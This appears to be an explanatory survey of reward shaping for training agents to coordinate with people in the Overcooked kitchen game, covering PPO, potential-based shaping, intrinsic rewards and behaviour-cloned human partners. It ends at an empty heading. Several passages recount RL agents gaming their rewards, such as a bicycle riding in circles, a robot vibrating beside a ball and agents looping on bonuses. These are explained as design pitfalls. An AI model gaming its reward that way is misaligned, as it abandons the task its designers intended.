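# Behaviour- and context-aware reward shaping for human-AI coordination

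## People and learned agents in a shared task

Human-AI coordination is the problem of getting a person and a learned agent to work well together on a task with a shared goal. The problem arises when a robot helps someone cook, or when a self-driving car shares the road with human drivers. Researchers mostly train such agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives numbers called rewards, and shifts towards the actions that tend to bring more reward.

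Training an agent to work with a person is hard because the reward usually arrives only when the pair finishes the joint task, which an untrained agent seldom manages, and because people don't act as a trained agent would. One response is reward shaping, which adds terms to the task reward. These terms can depend on how the partner behaves, and their weights can depend on how training is going. *BCR-DRL* (Hao, Nakisa and colleagues, 2024) combines the two in a "behavior- and context-aware reward". Another response leaves the reward alone and changes the partners that the agent trains with. The open question for both is whether the agent can work with people it has never met.

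### The formal setting

Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, describe the two-player task in the standard way. Time runs in discrete steps. At step $t$ the world is in a state $s_t$, which in a kitchen would cover where both players stand, what they hold and what each pot contains. Each player picks an action. The two actions together determine, possibly with some chance involved, the next state and a single reward $R$ that both players receive. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that assigns a probability to each action in each state. The agent follows $\pi_A$ and the human follows $\pi_H$, and their joint score is the expected discounted return:

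$$J(\pi_A,\pi_H)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t^{A},a_t^{H})\Big]$$

The discount $\gamma$, a number just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma=0.99$, a common choice, 20 points earned 100 steps later are worth about 7.3 now.

The return $J(\pi_A,\pi_H)$ depends on both the agent's policy and the person's, but the designer controls only the agent's. Ideally, the designer would maximise the average return over all the people the agent might meet. Nobody knows the distribution of those people, so every training method uses a substitute for it. If the substitute is one fixed program, the problem is much simpler because the partner's choices become part of how the environment responds to the agent, and ordinary single-agent reinforcement learning applies.

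Most of this work uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a learning algorithm that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) counts it among the most popular algorithms that learn from their own current play. In each cycle, the agent plays a batch of steps with its current policy. The algorithm then estimates the advantage of each action taken, which is how much better the result was than the policy's usual result from that state. A second network, the critic, learns to predict that usual result. Finally, the algorithm adjusts the policy to make actions with positive advantage more probable and the others less so, going over the same batch several times before collecting a new one.

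Reusing a batch is efficient but can wreck the policy, because many small steps on the same data add up to a large one. PPO guards against this with a clipped objective:

$$L=\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big]$$

Here $\hat A_t$ is the estimated advantage and $\rho_t$ is the action's new probability divided by its old one. With $\epsilon=0.2$, if an action has a positive advantage and an old probability of 0.10, raising its probability above 0.12 brings no further gain. Schulman and colleagues tested this clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best run gets 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 with neither clipping nor any other penalty, though the latter was negative because of a very low score on one task.

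PPO computes advantages from whatever reward it receives, so an added shaping term affects learning in the same way as the task reward. Many implementations also include an entropy bonus, a term in the objective that favours less predictable policies, so a PPO agent may already have some incentive to explore without a special exploration reward.

### Overcooked, and why its reward is sparse

Most of the experiments use a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, which Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. Two cooks share a small grid-shaped kitchen. Each has six actions: up, down, left, right, stay, and "interact", whose effect depends on what the cook is facing. If both cooks try to enter the same square, neither moves (*On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination*, 2024).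 The cooks put three onions into a pot, let the soup cook for 20 timesteps, scoop it into a dish and carry it to the serving area. Each soup served gives both cooks 20 points. An episode lasts 400 timesteps, and the aim is to serve as many soups as possible.

In the original game, the pot starts cooking automatically once it holds three onions. The version in *ToM2Vec* (2026) requires an extra "interact" action to start cooking and also accepts soups with one or two ingredients.

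The kitchen maps, called layouts, test different things. Five are standard:

- Cramped Room is a small shared space in which the players easily get in each other's way, so it mostly tests movement.
- Asymmetric Advantages gives each player a shorter route to different things. One is better placed to fill pots and the other to deliver, and the test is whether they divide the work accordingly.
- Coordination Ring has a central obstacle. The players must travel between opposite corners without blocking one another, which means settling who goes which way round.
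- Forced Coordination rules out collisions, but neither player can serve a soup alone, so they need a joint strategy.
- Counter Circuit rewards a trick that is easy to miss: passing onions across the counter is quicker than carrying them around it.

A single soup takes nine correct interactions. Six are for picking up three onions and dropping each into the pot, and three are for taking a dish, scooping the soup and serving it. The players must also walk, turn to face the right tile and wait for the pot. Only the ninth interaction, serving the soup, earns the 20 points. An agent at the start of training acts almost at random, and if no episode in a batch contains a served soup, every return in the batch is zero. The batch then gives PPO no evidence that dropping an onion into a pot was any better than dropping it on a counter. The reward matches the designer's goal exactly, but it is sparse,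 meaning that it arrives too rarely to learn from.

A stage reward is given for completing an intermediate step. Carroll and colleagues rewarded the agent for putting an onion in a pot, picking up a dish while a soup was cooking, and picking up a soup with a dish. The agent therefore received a positive signal the first time it put an onion in a pot, even by accident. The researchers reduced these rewards linearly to zero during training, so that by the end the agent was rewarded only for serving soups.

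Researchers set these amounts differently. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives 3, 3 and 5 points for the three events, which adds up to 17 points per soup on top of the 20 for serving it. *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021) gives one point for each ingredient put in the pot, or 3 per soup, compared with 20 for serving it. In *VS-Bench* (2025), a test for models that take images and text, the steps of one soup earn 10 points and serving it earns another 10. The points for steps count towards the final score, so a score of 20 can mean either that one soup was served or that two were cooked and plated but never delivered. Hao and colleagues, by contrast, report only the sparse reward.

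The environment supplies the extrinsic reward, which is the sparse reward plus any stage rewards. An intrinsic reward comes from the agents' own behaviour, such as how unusual an action was, whether or not it helped make soup.

### Why a good partner for itself may be a bad partner for a person

The simplest way to give an agent a training partner is self-play, in which the agent practises with copies of itself. Self-play has produced programs that beat human experts at chess and Go without training with humans, but this success does not show that it would also produce good teammates.

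Carroll and colleagues use two small games to show why an agent that expects people to play well might do badly when it shares a task with them. In each game, the agent goes left or right, and then the person does. The first game is competitive, so the person wants the agent's score to be low. The agent avoids the left branch because a strong opponent could hurt it there, and goes right, expecting 3 points. The person makes a mistake, and the agent gets 7. In the second game, the two share a payoff. The agent goes left, expecting a sensible partner to pick the option worth 8 points. The person picks the other option, and both get 1, the worst outcome in the game.

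The agent made the same kind of assumption both times. Against an opponent, assuming perfect play gives a guaranteed minimum, and any mistake can only raise the score. With a partner, it gives the best possible case, and mistakes lower it. Suppose the agent could have had a certain 5 by going right in the second game. If the person errs with probability $p$, going left is worth $8-7p$ on average, so the safe option wins once $p$ exceeds 3/7, or about 43%. An agent that takes $p$ to be zero will go left every time. Knowing how people actually behave is worth points here in a way that it isn't in the competitive game, where the agent's 3 was safe regardless. (Agents trained by methods like self-play had done well in mixed human-AI teams in the video games Dota and Capture the Flag, but Carroll and colleagues suspect that individual skill carried those teams.)

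Coordination can also fail when nobody makes a mistake. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten identical levers and get 1 point if they choose the same one. Two copies of an agent trained together (self-play) settle on a lever and always score 1. If one of them is then paired with an agent that was trained separately and settled on a different lever, the two score nothing. Such a choice is a convention, like driving on the left. It is one of several equally good ways to coordinate, and it works only if both partners follow it. If one lever gives 0.9 points instead of 1, strangers should choose it because it is the only lever they can single out. Guessing among the other nine would score about 0.11 on average. Self-play never finds this solution because copies that train together can agree on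 one of the other levers and score 1.

Conventions between trained agents can be stranger than that. Carroll and colleagues mention agents for the card game Hanabi that came to use a hint of "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable, which a person would have no way of guessing.

An easy way to check for this problem is cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs of the same method. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025, *OvercookedV2*) and Kang and colleagues both did this with ten PPO agents trained by self-play. The agents' average scores were as follows.

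| Layout | Self-play / cross-play, Gessler and colleagues | Self-play / cross-play, Kang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 / 257 | 253 / 187 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 / 278 | 500 / 499 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 / 96 | 287 / 41 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 / 138 | 200 / 10 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 / 59 | 158 / 32 |

Both groups found a large loss in the last three layouts and almost none in Asymmetric Advantages. They disagree about Cramped Room and report very different losses in Forced Coordination, so the results depend a good deal on how the agents were trained. Absolute scores are not comparable between papers. Gessler and colleagues attribute much of the drop in cross-play to agents meeting situations they had never practised, so a drop need not mean that the agents' conventions clash. This is also their main criticism of Overcooked as a test.

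An unseen partner is one who was absent from the agent's training, and coordinating with such a partner without practice is called zero-shot coordination. Hu and colleagues' strict definition requires that the agent's policy be fixed before the two meet and that the partner also come from a method designed for coordinating with strangers. People don't meet the second condition, but later authors, including Yu and colleagues, use the term for human partners too.

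### Where human behaviour can enter

Information about how people act can reach an agent at four points, and papers that promise "human-aware" agents often mean quite different ones.

The most direct way to prepare an agent to work with people is through its training partner. Carroll and colleagues trained an agent beside a program that imitates recorded human play, and it did better with real people than self-play agents did. The partner needn't come from human data. Kang and colleagues penalised partners for going near chosen states, so the partners had to find other ways of doing the task.

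Behaviour can also be part of what the agent observes. In Overcooked, both players see the whole kitchen but not each other's intentions. Kang and colleagues therefore trained a separate network to predict the partner's action and fed the prediction into the agent's policy. Without the prediction, the cross-play score in Counter Circuit fell from 168 to 142. Scores varied by about 30 points between training runs, so this is modest evidence that the prediction helps.

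Hao and colleagues change only the reward that PPO optimizes, keeping the partner and the policy's input the same. They add an intrinsic term that compares the probability of the agent's action with what its policy would do if only the human had acted.

Finally, the agent can adapt during play. Yu and colleagues recommend that the policy take the episode's history as input, so that it can infer what its current partner wants. *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2021) proposes separating what the agent learns about the rules of the task from what it learns about a given partner's conventions. With a new partner, the agent keeps the first part and relearns only the second.

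A reward for responding to the partner is used only during training. BCR-DRL calculates rewards inside the training loop, whose only output is the trained policy network. When the agent later works with a new partner, it receives no reward, so it can adapt only if the policy already responds differently to different observations.

This limits what reward design can do. Suppose one person in Coordination Ring always insists on going clockwise and another gives way when blocked. When each meets the agent head-on, the kitchen may look exactly the same. A policy that uses only the current state must then respond to both in the same way, whatever reward it was trained on. To tell them apart, the agent needs memory of what happened earlier in the episode. The 2019 agents of Carroll and colleagues had no such memory because their networks processed only the current state. The agents of Kang and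 colleagues include a recurrent layer, which carries information from one step to the next. An agent could keep learning from rewards after deployment, but that is more training, with the new person as the training partner.

The word "context" is similarly ambiguous. In *PECAN* (2023), it means information about what kind of partner the agent has. This is context in the ordinary sense of the situation inside the task, including who else is in it. The agent receives this information while playing and performs well only when it is correct. It does worse when given a random context.

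Hao and colleagues use "context" to mean the state of training: how much sparse reward has accumulated, how unstable the rewards are, and how far learning has progressed. BCR-DRL uses such quantities to set the weights on its reward terms, and recomputes the weights once per epoch, a fixed block of training steps. Within an epoch, the weights do not change with what the human is doing, such as filling a pot or standing in the doorway. The weights are not used after training, so an agent trained with a context-aware reward can still receive no information about which partner it is working with.

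## Reward shaping and what it leaves unchanged

An agent trained with reward shaping maximises $R'=R+F$, the task reward plus a shaping term such as the stage rewards for onions and dishes. Designers add $F$ to speed up learning, but the policy that maximises $R'$ may be bad at the task.

In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the start, as Klassen (2016) recounts in lecture slides on reward shaping. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, mention a football-playing robot that received a reward for touching the ball and learned to stand next to it and vibrate.

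It is easy to invent a kitchen version. Suppose a designer gives 3 points for every dish the agent picks up. An agent that picks up a dish and puts it down again once every 4 steps collects 100 bonuses in a 400-step episode, or 300 points. Serving ten soups earns 200 points, plus 30 for the ten dishes needed, so the agent does better by never cooking. The size of the bonus matters: with $b$ points per dish, the loop earns $100b$ and the cook earns $200+10b$, so the loop wins once $b$ exceeds about 2.2. (Carroll and colleagues rewarded dish pickups only while a soup was cooking, which makes this loophole much narrower.)

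Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that has no such loopholes. The designer chooses a potential $\Phi$, a function that gives a number to every state, and the agent receives the discounted change in it:

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

In the kitchen, let $\Phi$ be 3 whenever the agent holds a dish and 0 otherwise. Without discounting ($\gamma=1$), picking up a dish adds 3 to the reward and putting it down subtracts 3, so the loop adds nothing and ten soups still earn 200. With $\gamma=0.99$, picking up the dish adds 2.97, holding it for a step subtracts 0.03 and putting it down subtracts 3. If the agent holds the dish for one step before putting it down, the discounted total is $2.97-0.99\times0.03-0.99^2\times3$, which is 0.

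### Why the optimal policies survive

The same cancellation happens along any path through any set of states. Over an episode of $N$ steps, the shaping terms add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The potential of each state between the start and the end is added when the agent arrives and subtracted when it leaves, with the same discount both times, so these terms cancel and only the first and last potentials remain. The agent cannot change $\Phi(s_0)$, because the starting state is fixed before it acts. In a task that goes on forever, $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ shrinks to zero as $N$ grows, as long as the potential is bounded.

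However, an Overcooked episode stops after 400 steps, and the agent influences the final state. With the dish potential and no discounting, the agent could gain 3 points by ending the episode with a dish in its hands. Setting the potential to zero at the last step prevents this, a fix that Forbes and colleagues credit to Grzes (2017).

The theorem is often written in terms of the Q-value $Q^\pi(s,a)$, the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ afterwards. Shaping changes this to $Q^\pi(s,a)-\Phi(s)$. The values of all actions in a given state shift by the same amount, so the best action stays the same. Klassen points out that the identity holds for every policy, not only an optimal one, so a policy that is nearly optimal under the shaped reward is also nearly optimal for the task.

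Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: for any shaping term that does not have the potential form, there is some environment in which it changes the optimal policy. A designer who doesn't know how the environment works therefore needs the potential form to be sure of leaving the optimal policy unchanged. Other shaping terms may also leave it unchanged in some environments. For example, a bonus for putting an onion in a pot is hard to collect repeatedly if nobody can take the onion out again. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the theorem by characterising all the changes to a reward that preserve the optimal policies in a given task.

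### A potential is a first guess

Shaping subtracts $\Phi(s)$ from the value of the state and from the value of every action in it, so the ranking of actions and the advantages that PPO estimates stay the same. An agent with a perfect critic would therefore gain nothing from shaping. The benefit comes early in training, when the critic has not yet learned anything about soups and the shaping term supplies the missing information.

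*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that, for several algorithms that learn Q-values, a learner that receives potential-based rewards makes the same updates as one that gets no shaping but starts with the potential added to its initial Q-values. A potential is therefore a first guess about how good each state is. A bad guess slows training but does not change the optimal policies.

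The best choice of $\Phi(s)$ is $V^*(s)$, the return that an optimal policy would get from $s$. Under the shaped reward, the best action in each state then has an expected immediate reward of zero and every worse action has a negative one, so the agent only needs to look one step ahead. Designers don't know $V^*$ before training, so they approximate it. In a grid world where a move succeeds 80% of the time, Ng and colleagues used the negative of the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8. For a task with several subgoals, they used a potential that rises as the agent completes them. In a shared kitchen, $V^*$ also depends on the partner. A state in which the partner stands at the pot with the third onion has a high value if the partner is about to drop it in, and a lower value if the partner tends to wander off.

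A poorly chosen potential can do no harm and still not help the agent learn. In *BAMDP Shaping*, Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) trained PPO agents on Mountain Car, in which a car in a valley must rock back and forth to build up enough speed to climb out. The agent loses a point per step until it reaches the goal. When the researchers added a reward for the car's distance from the bottom of the valley, the agent learned to avoid the goal and keep collecting the bonus. When they used the same distance as a potential, the agent stopped doing this but learned no better than it did without shaping. They suggest this was because the agent was penalised each time the car rolled back, which it has to do to get out of the valley.

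In *ARMS*, Abboud and Gal (2026) found a similarly small benefit with 16 agents that had to reach a series of goals on a grid without colliding. They delivered the agents' reward in batches. With a batch every 20 steps, a potential based on distance raised the total reward from 1,213 to 1,307. With a batch every 10 steps, the total was 1,619 without the potential and 1,601 with it. The standard deviations between training runs were around 80 or more, so neither difference is large.

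### Two players and two conventions

With two learners, no single policy is optimal, because each one's best policy depends on what the other does. The usual substitute is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies where neither player can do better by changing only their own. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, proved that potential-based shaping preserves the whole set of Nash equilibria in games that move from state to state. Each player may have a different potential, as long as it is zero in terminal states. The proof resembles the single-agent one. An equilibrium is defined by inequalities between a player's expected returns, and shaping subtracts $\Phi_i(s)$ from both sides.

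Lu and colleagues also proved that only potential-based shaping gives this guarantee for every game. Devlin and Kudenko published the other half of the result, that potential-based shaping does give the guarantee, while the paper by Lu and colleagues was under review.

Preserving the set of equilibria does not determine which one the agents learn. In a corridor like the one in Coordination Ring, a pair might earn 10 points if both go clockwise, 10 if both go anticlockwise, and 0 if they choose differently. Both conventions are equilibria, with or without shaping. If the potential is a little higher along the clockwise route, perhaps because the designer measured the distance to the pot that way round, self-play may tip both copies slightly towards clockwise early in training. If each copy goes clockwise 55% of the time, the other earns 5.5 points on average by going clockwise and 4.5 by going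 anticlockwise. Training then pushes each copy to go clockwise more often, which widens the gap. The pair ends up with the best possible score of 10 points, which is consistent with the theorem.

The agent then meets a person who goes anticlockwise 70% of the time. It goes clockwise and earns 3 points on average, when going anticlockwise would have earned 7. Potential-based shaping is not designed to prevent this, because an equilibrium only describes partners who both keep to it. Shaping can accidentally determine which convention the agent learns, and the self-play score does not show when that convention is the wrong one.

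Ordinary shaping has a much stronger theoretical basis when an agent trains with a fixed human model than in self-play. The model is part of the environment, so the single-agent theorem applies, provided the state includes any earlier events the model remembers. For example, if the model goes anticlockwise 70% of the time, anticlockwise is the only best response, earning 7 points on average against 3 for clockwise, and no potential can change that.

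But the theorem covers the best response to the model, and the model may be wrong. Suppose the recorded players preferred clockwise, so the model goes clockwise 60% of the time. The best response to it is clockwise, which earns 6 in training but only 3 with the person above. Potential-based shaping leaves that best response unchanged, so it doesn't correct the mistake. The theorem also requires a fixed partner. If the partner is still learning, only the weaker result about equilibria applies.

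### Rewards that have no potential

Many intrinsic rewards cannot be written as the change in a function of the state, because they depend on what the agent has already learned. Curiosity rewards the agent for observations that its prediction network gets wrong, so the same step in the same kitchen earns a smaller reward each time the network improves. BCR-DRL's intrinsic rewards depend on the agent's own policy, so they change whenever the policy does. In the noisy TV problem, a well-known failure of curiosity, an agent in a maze finds a screen showing random images, which it can never learn to predict, and stays in front of it.

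Reducing the weight on an intrinsic reward until the problem disappears is a common remedy, but it gives no guarantee. If a weight $w$ stays constant within each episode, $w$ times a potential-based term is also potential-based, with potential $w\Phi$, so a designer can recompute $w$ between episodes without changing the optimal policies. For a reward that is not potential-based, changing the weight can change which policy is optimal, as happens when the dish bonus crosses 2.2 points.

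#### Paying the reward back

Forbes and colleagues noticed that any stream of rewards almost has the potential form already. Let $U_t$ be the discounted total of the intrinsic rewards from step $t$ to the end of the episode. Then $F_t=U_t-\gamma U_{t+1}$, which is the potential form with $\Phi_t=-U_t$. Only the last step needs to change. Their method, potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM), gives the agent its intrinsic rewards as usual and takes them all back at the end:

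$$F'_{N-1}=-\sum_{n=0}^{N-2}\gamma^{\,n+1-N}F_n$$

The intrinsic rewards in every episode then sum to zero. PBIM requires that episodes end and that no intrinsic reward depend on the agent's later actions. Most curiosity rewards meet the second condition, but empowerment, which rewards an agent for being in states where its future actions have a large effect, generally does not.

Deducting the intrinsic reward at the end of an episode can temporarily mislead the agent. If intrinsic rewards are mostly positive, states near the end seem much worse than they are because the deduction happens there. Forbes and colleagues therefore offer a version that first subtracts the average intrinsic reward. In two small grid environments, PBIM kept agents from settling on suboptimal policies and sometimes sped up training.

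Subtracting the bonuses at the end becomes a serious problem in long episodes. To account for discounting, each bonus is multiplied by $\gamma^{n+1-N}$ before it is subtracted, and this factor grows exponentially with the delay. For the dish loop with $\gamma=0.99$ and 400 steps, the final subtraction is about 165 points for the first 3-point bonus and about 4,100 for the whole loop, while a soup earns only 20. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very sparse rewards and long episodes. The PBIM agents never scored a point, though each version was run only once. Generalized reward matching (GRM), which generalises PBIM, subtracts each reward's discounted equivalent after a fixed delay. It worked best with a delay of one step, but even then it did worse than the unmodified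 curiosity reward.

#### Rewards that run out

Lidayan and colleagues object to the repayment on other grounds. If an agent receives a reward for finding something out, taking the reward back at the end of the episode makes little sense, because the agent still knows it in the next episode. They instead let the potential depend on the entire training history $h_t$, including earlier episodes:

$$F(h_t)=\gamma\,\phi(h_t)-\phi(h_{t-1})$$

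A Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP) treats what the agent has learned so far as part of the state, so a "policy" in a BAMDP is a whole learning algorithm. Lidayan and colleagues proved that potentials over histories always preserve the best learning algorithm, and that no other form of shaping is guaranteed to. This result applies directly to meta-learning, in which one training process searches for a good learner.

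Training an ordinary agent requires a stronger condition, which is that the potential is bounded and never decreases during training. The only part of an episode's total shaping reward that depends on the policy is then the potential at the end. Because the potential is bounded and can only increase, there is a point after which it never rises by more than some small $\epsilon$. From then on, the shaping can make a bad policy look better by at most $\epsilon$. The theorem doesn't establish when that point occurs, so it offers little reassurance about a training run that stops early.

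A kitchen potential of this kind could count how many of the nine interactions for a soup the pair has ever completed. It would stop rising at nine, and picking up the same dish again would add nothing. In Mountain Car, Lidayan and colleagues used the greatest distance the car had reached so far in training, smoothed over time, as the potential. The agent learned to reach the goal sooner than without shaping, and it did not learn to avoid the goal.

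Fluctuating rewards don't satisfy the condition. In another experiment, an agent chose among 100 levers, only one of which gave a reward. With an entropy bonus, the agent kept switching between the rewarding lever and the others because switching gave more total reward. With a potential that counted the levers tried so far, it explored more at first and then settled on the rewarding lever. A fluctuating reward sometimes has parts that can be converted separately, but the designer has to work out how.

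#### Fading the reward out

Policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES), which Behboudian and colleagues published in 2022, multiplies the shaping reward by a coefficient that starts at 1 and falls by $1/C$ per episode until it reaches zero. After that the agent trains on the task reward alone, so the optimal policies are those of the original task. The fading stage rewards of Carroll and colleagues use the same idea. This approach works for any shaping reward, provided enough training remains after the fade for the agent to unlearn whatever it learned from the shaping reward.

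In Montezuma's Revenge, Forbes and colleagues set the curiosity reward's coefficient to reach zero halfway through training. The agent did well at first, got rapidly worse as the halfway point approached, and never recovered. It evidently still needed the curiosity reward to reach the places where it could score points.

Fading out the shaping also cannot undo a choice between conventions. If the shaping led two copies to go clockwise, then once it is gone, each still earns 10 if both keep going clockwise and would earn 0 by switching alone.

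#### Correcting only the harmful part

Forbes and colleagues designed action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS) to let an agent keep its intrinsic rewards throughout training. It uses separate critics for extrinsic and intrinsic returns, and adjusts the intrinsic reward when it would reverse a preference based on extrinsic returns. Suppose an agent following its current policy can expect 10 more points from soups and 2 from intrinsic rewards, 12 in total. Fetching a spare dish would reduce the expected soup points to 8, earn an intrinsic reward of 3 now, and leave 2 intrinsic points to come. The total would be 13, so the agent would fetch the dish. ADOPS cuts the intrinsic reward by slightly more than 1, which brings the total just below 12. If an action were at least as good as usual for the task but the intrinsic reward made it look worse, ADOPS would raise the intrinsic reward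 instead.

Intrinsic returns can therefore still differ between actions, which PBIM rules out. The proof requires neither fixed episodes nor independence from future actions. It does assume that the value estimates are accurate and that the learning algorithm does not settle on a policy when the shaped reward clearly favours another that differs only in its action in one state.

Accurate values are hardest to get at the start of training, when sparse rewards are most troublesome. Until a soup has been served in training, the critic can't reliably estimate whether fetching a dish helps. Forbes and colleagues therefore phased in the correction. This variant scored higher in Montezuma's Revenge than the plain curiosity reward, with $p=0.038$ over 20 runs each, and all the ADOPS variants beat PIES. These results are good evidence for one single-player game. With a partner, the critic's estimates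 would depend on the partner used in training, so if the pair had a convention of moving clockwise, ADOPS would prevent an intrinsic reward for trying the other way from changing it.

#### Keeping the ranking

Abboud and Gal replace the task reward altogether. Two reward functions are total-order equivalent if they rank every pair of trajectories (complete records of play) in the same order. Abboud and Gal prove that swapping one for the other preserves an agent's best responses to any fixed partners. If every agent's new reward is equivalent to its old one, the Nash equilibria therefore stay the same too.

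The proof requires a deterministic environment. It also assumes that the partners' actions can be predicted from their histories, which is not true of a person who sometimes makes mistakes. When outcomes depend on chance, knowing their order is not enough to determine the best choice. Suppose an agent can take a certain 5 points, or rely on a partner who will bring the total to 8 or to 1 with equal probability. Taking the 5 is better, because relying on the partner yields 4.5 on average. Replacing the 5 with a 2 keeps the three outcomes in the same order but makes relying on the partner the better choice.

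ARMS, their method, also only approximates the condition. It trains a network to give the higher score to whichever of two 16-step segments has more task reward, and agents then train on the network's output. With 16 agents and rewards given every 20 steps, ARMS raised the total reward to 2,156, against 1,307 for the distance potential. Yet the 16 agents together reached only about one goal every 500 steps. The environment gave a reward for each waypoint on the route, and Abboud and Gal found that agents could step back and forth to keep earning it, a loophole that remains under any shaped reward that keeps the original ranking.

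Stronger incentives to explore raised this to about eight goals per 256-step episode. On 50 maps absent from training, the ARMS agents then had about a third fewer collisions than agents with no shaping. However, all the agents shared one policy, so each agent's partners were copies of itself.

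## Models of the human partner

Potential-based shaping cannot correct a wrong human model, so how well an agent works with people after training depends heavily on how closely its human model resembles them.

A partner model can predict the partner's next action. In Overcooked, it gives a probability to each of the six actions in the current state, which a network can learn to do from recorded play. A model can also infer the partner's current goal, such as fetching a dish, which spans several actions. It usually does this by calculating how probable the person's recent movements would be under each possible goal. A partner's strategy, such as filling the pots and leaving the serving to others, can last for a whole game. An agent can recognise it by comparing the partner's actions with those of several known types of player.

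Skill and bias describe how a person departs from the best play. In a simple model of skill, a person with four possible moves picks the best one with probability $q+(1-q)/4$ and each of the others with probability $(1-q)/4$. If someone makes the best move 70% of the time, $q$ is 0.6. This model treats all mistakes as random, so it misses biases, which produce the same mistake repeatedly. Hanina, Mirsky and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Human Rationality in Ad-hoc Teamwork*, argue that a robot has to learn how people actually play because it cannot assume they will act optimally or make their intentions easy to read.

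### Copying recorded players

Behaviour cloning treats predicting a person's next action as a classification problem. The network receives a description of the state and outputs a probability for each action, and training makes the recorded actions more probable. The error measure, cross-entropy, is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gave to the action the person took. The error is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 3.0 for a probability of 0.05. The finished clone can play the person's part while an agent trains beside it, so the inferred human behaviour affects the agent through its training partner.

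Carroll and colleagues recorded pairs of people playing Overcooked through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They discarded games that ended early or scored below roughly what one person could manage alone. This left 16 games in Cramped Room, 17 in Asymmetric Advantages, 16 in Coordination Ring, 12 in Forced Coordination and 15 in Counter Circuit, with each game lasting about 1,200 timesteps.

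The games for each layout were split at random into two halves, and separate clones were trained on each half. A clone from one half served as the training partner, while a clone from the other was kept back for testing as the human proxy. In Forced Coordination, each clone learned from about six games.

Because the data were scarce, the clones received a hand-designed summary of the kitchen in 64 numbers, such as the distance to the nearest onion, while the reinforcement learning agents received the full map. The clones still sometimes got stuck, for example by repeatedly walking into each other, probably because the recordings contained few such situations to learn from. Carroll and colleagues added a rule that made a clone act at random after three or more timesteps in the same position.

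They trained five clones on each half and chose by hand which to use. They preferred a proxy that scored slightly higher than the training clone, because a clone usually plays a little worse than the person it imitates. Most clones paired with themselves scored about as well as an average person in the first three layouts, but much lower in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit.

### Training with a clone

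PPO_BC is an agent trained by PPO with a clone as its partner. Carroll and colleagues found that an agent trained with a competent clone from the start often failed to learn the game, because it could let the clone earn the reward alone. They therefore began with self-play and gradually replaced it with training beside the clone. This was unnecessary in Forced Coordination, because neither player can score there without the other.

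PPO_BC was compared with self-play and population-based training. The population had three agents, which trained in every pairing. At regular intervals, a copy of the best agent with slightly altered training settings replaced the worst one.

All the agents then played with the human proxy. The self-play and population-trained agents, which had scored very well with their own training partners, struggled to match a plain clone put in the agent's place. PPO_BC did better than both, but not as well as an agent trained with the proxy itself. The remaining gap comes from training with an inaccurate model. The gap with a real person is probably larger, since the two clones came from the same small pool of recordings.

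Carroll and colleagues recruited 60 people for a between-subjects user study, in which each person played all five layouts with only one of the three kinds of agent. PPO_BC scored highest in three layouts and about as high as the better alternative in the other two. The kind of agent had a statistically significant effect on the score ($F(2,224)=6.49$, $p<.01$), and PPO_BC beat both self-play ($p=.01$) and population-based training ($p<.01$). In some cases, a person paired with PPO_BC also scored significantly higher than two people playing together.

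The analysis left out 41 games. Some were broken, and in many others the participant mostly watched the agent or got in its way, apparently to see what it would do. With the uncooperative games included, the overall effect was smaller ($F(2,250)=4.10$). The paper gives $p<.01$ for this effect, but that $F$ value corresponds to a $p$ of about .018. The lead over self-play fell just short of significance ($p=.06$), so that result depends partly on excluding the uncooperative games.

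Carroll and colleagues attribute the weaker results in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit to the clones, which modelled people very poorly in those layouts. An agent that trains with such a clone adapts to the wrong partner behaviour, as a self-play agent does.

Where the clones were better, the agents' play suggests why. In Asymmetric Advantages, self-play agents used only the top pot. When a person filled the bottom pot, the agent stood waiting for soup from the top one. PPO_BC learned to use both. In Coordination Ring, self-play agents usually expected movement in only one direction and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. PPO_BC kept to the shorter route when carrying a dish to the pot, but tended to adapt to the person's route when carrying onions. Carroll and colleagues present these observations as speculation, not measured effects.

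### Human data or mere variety

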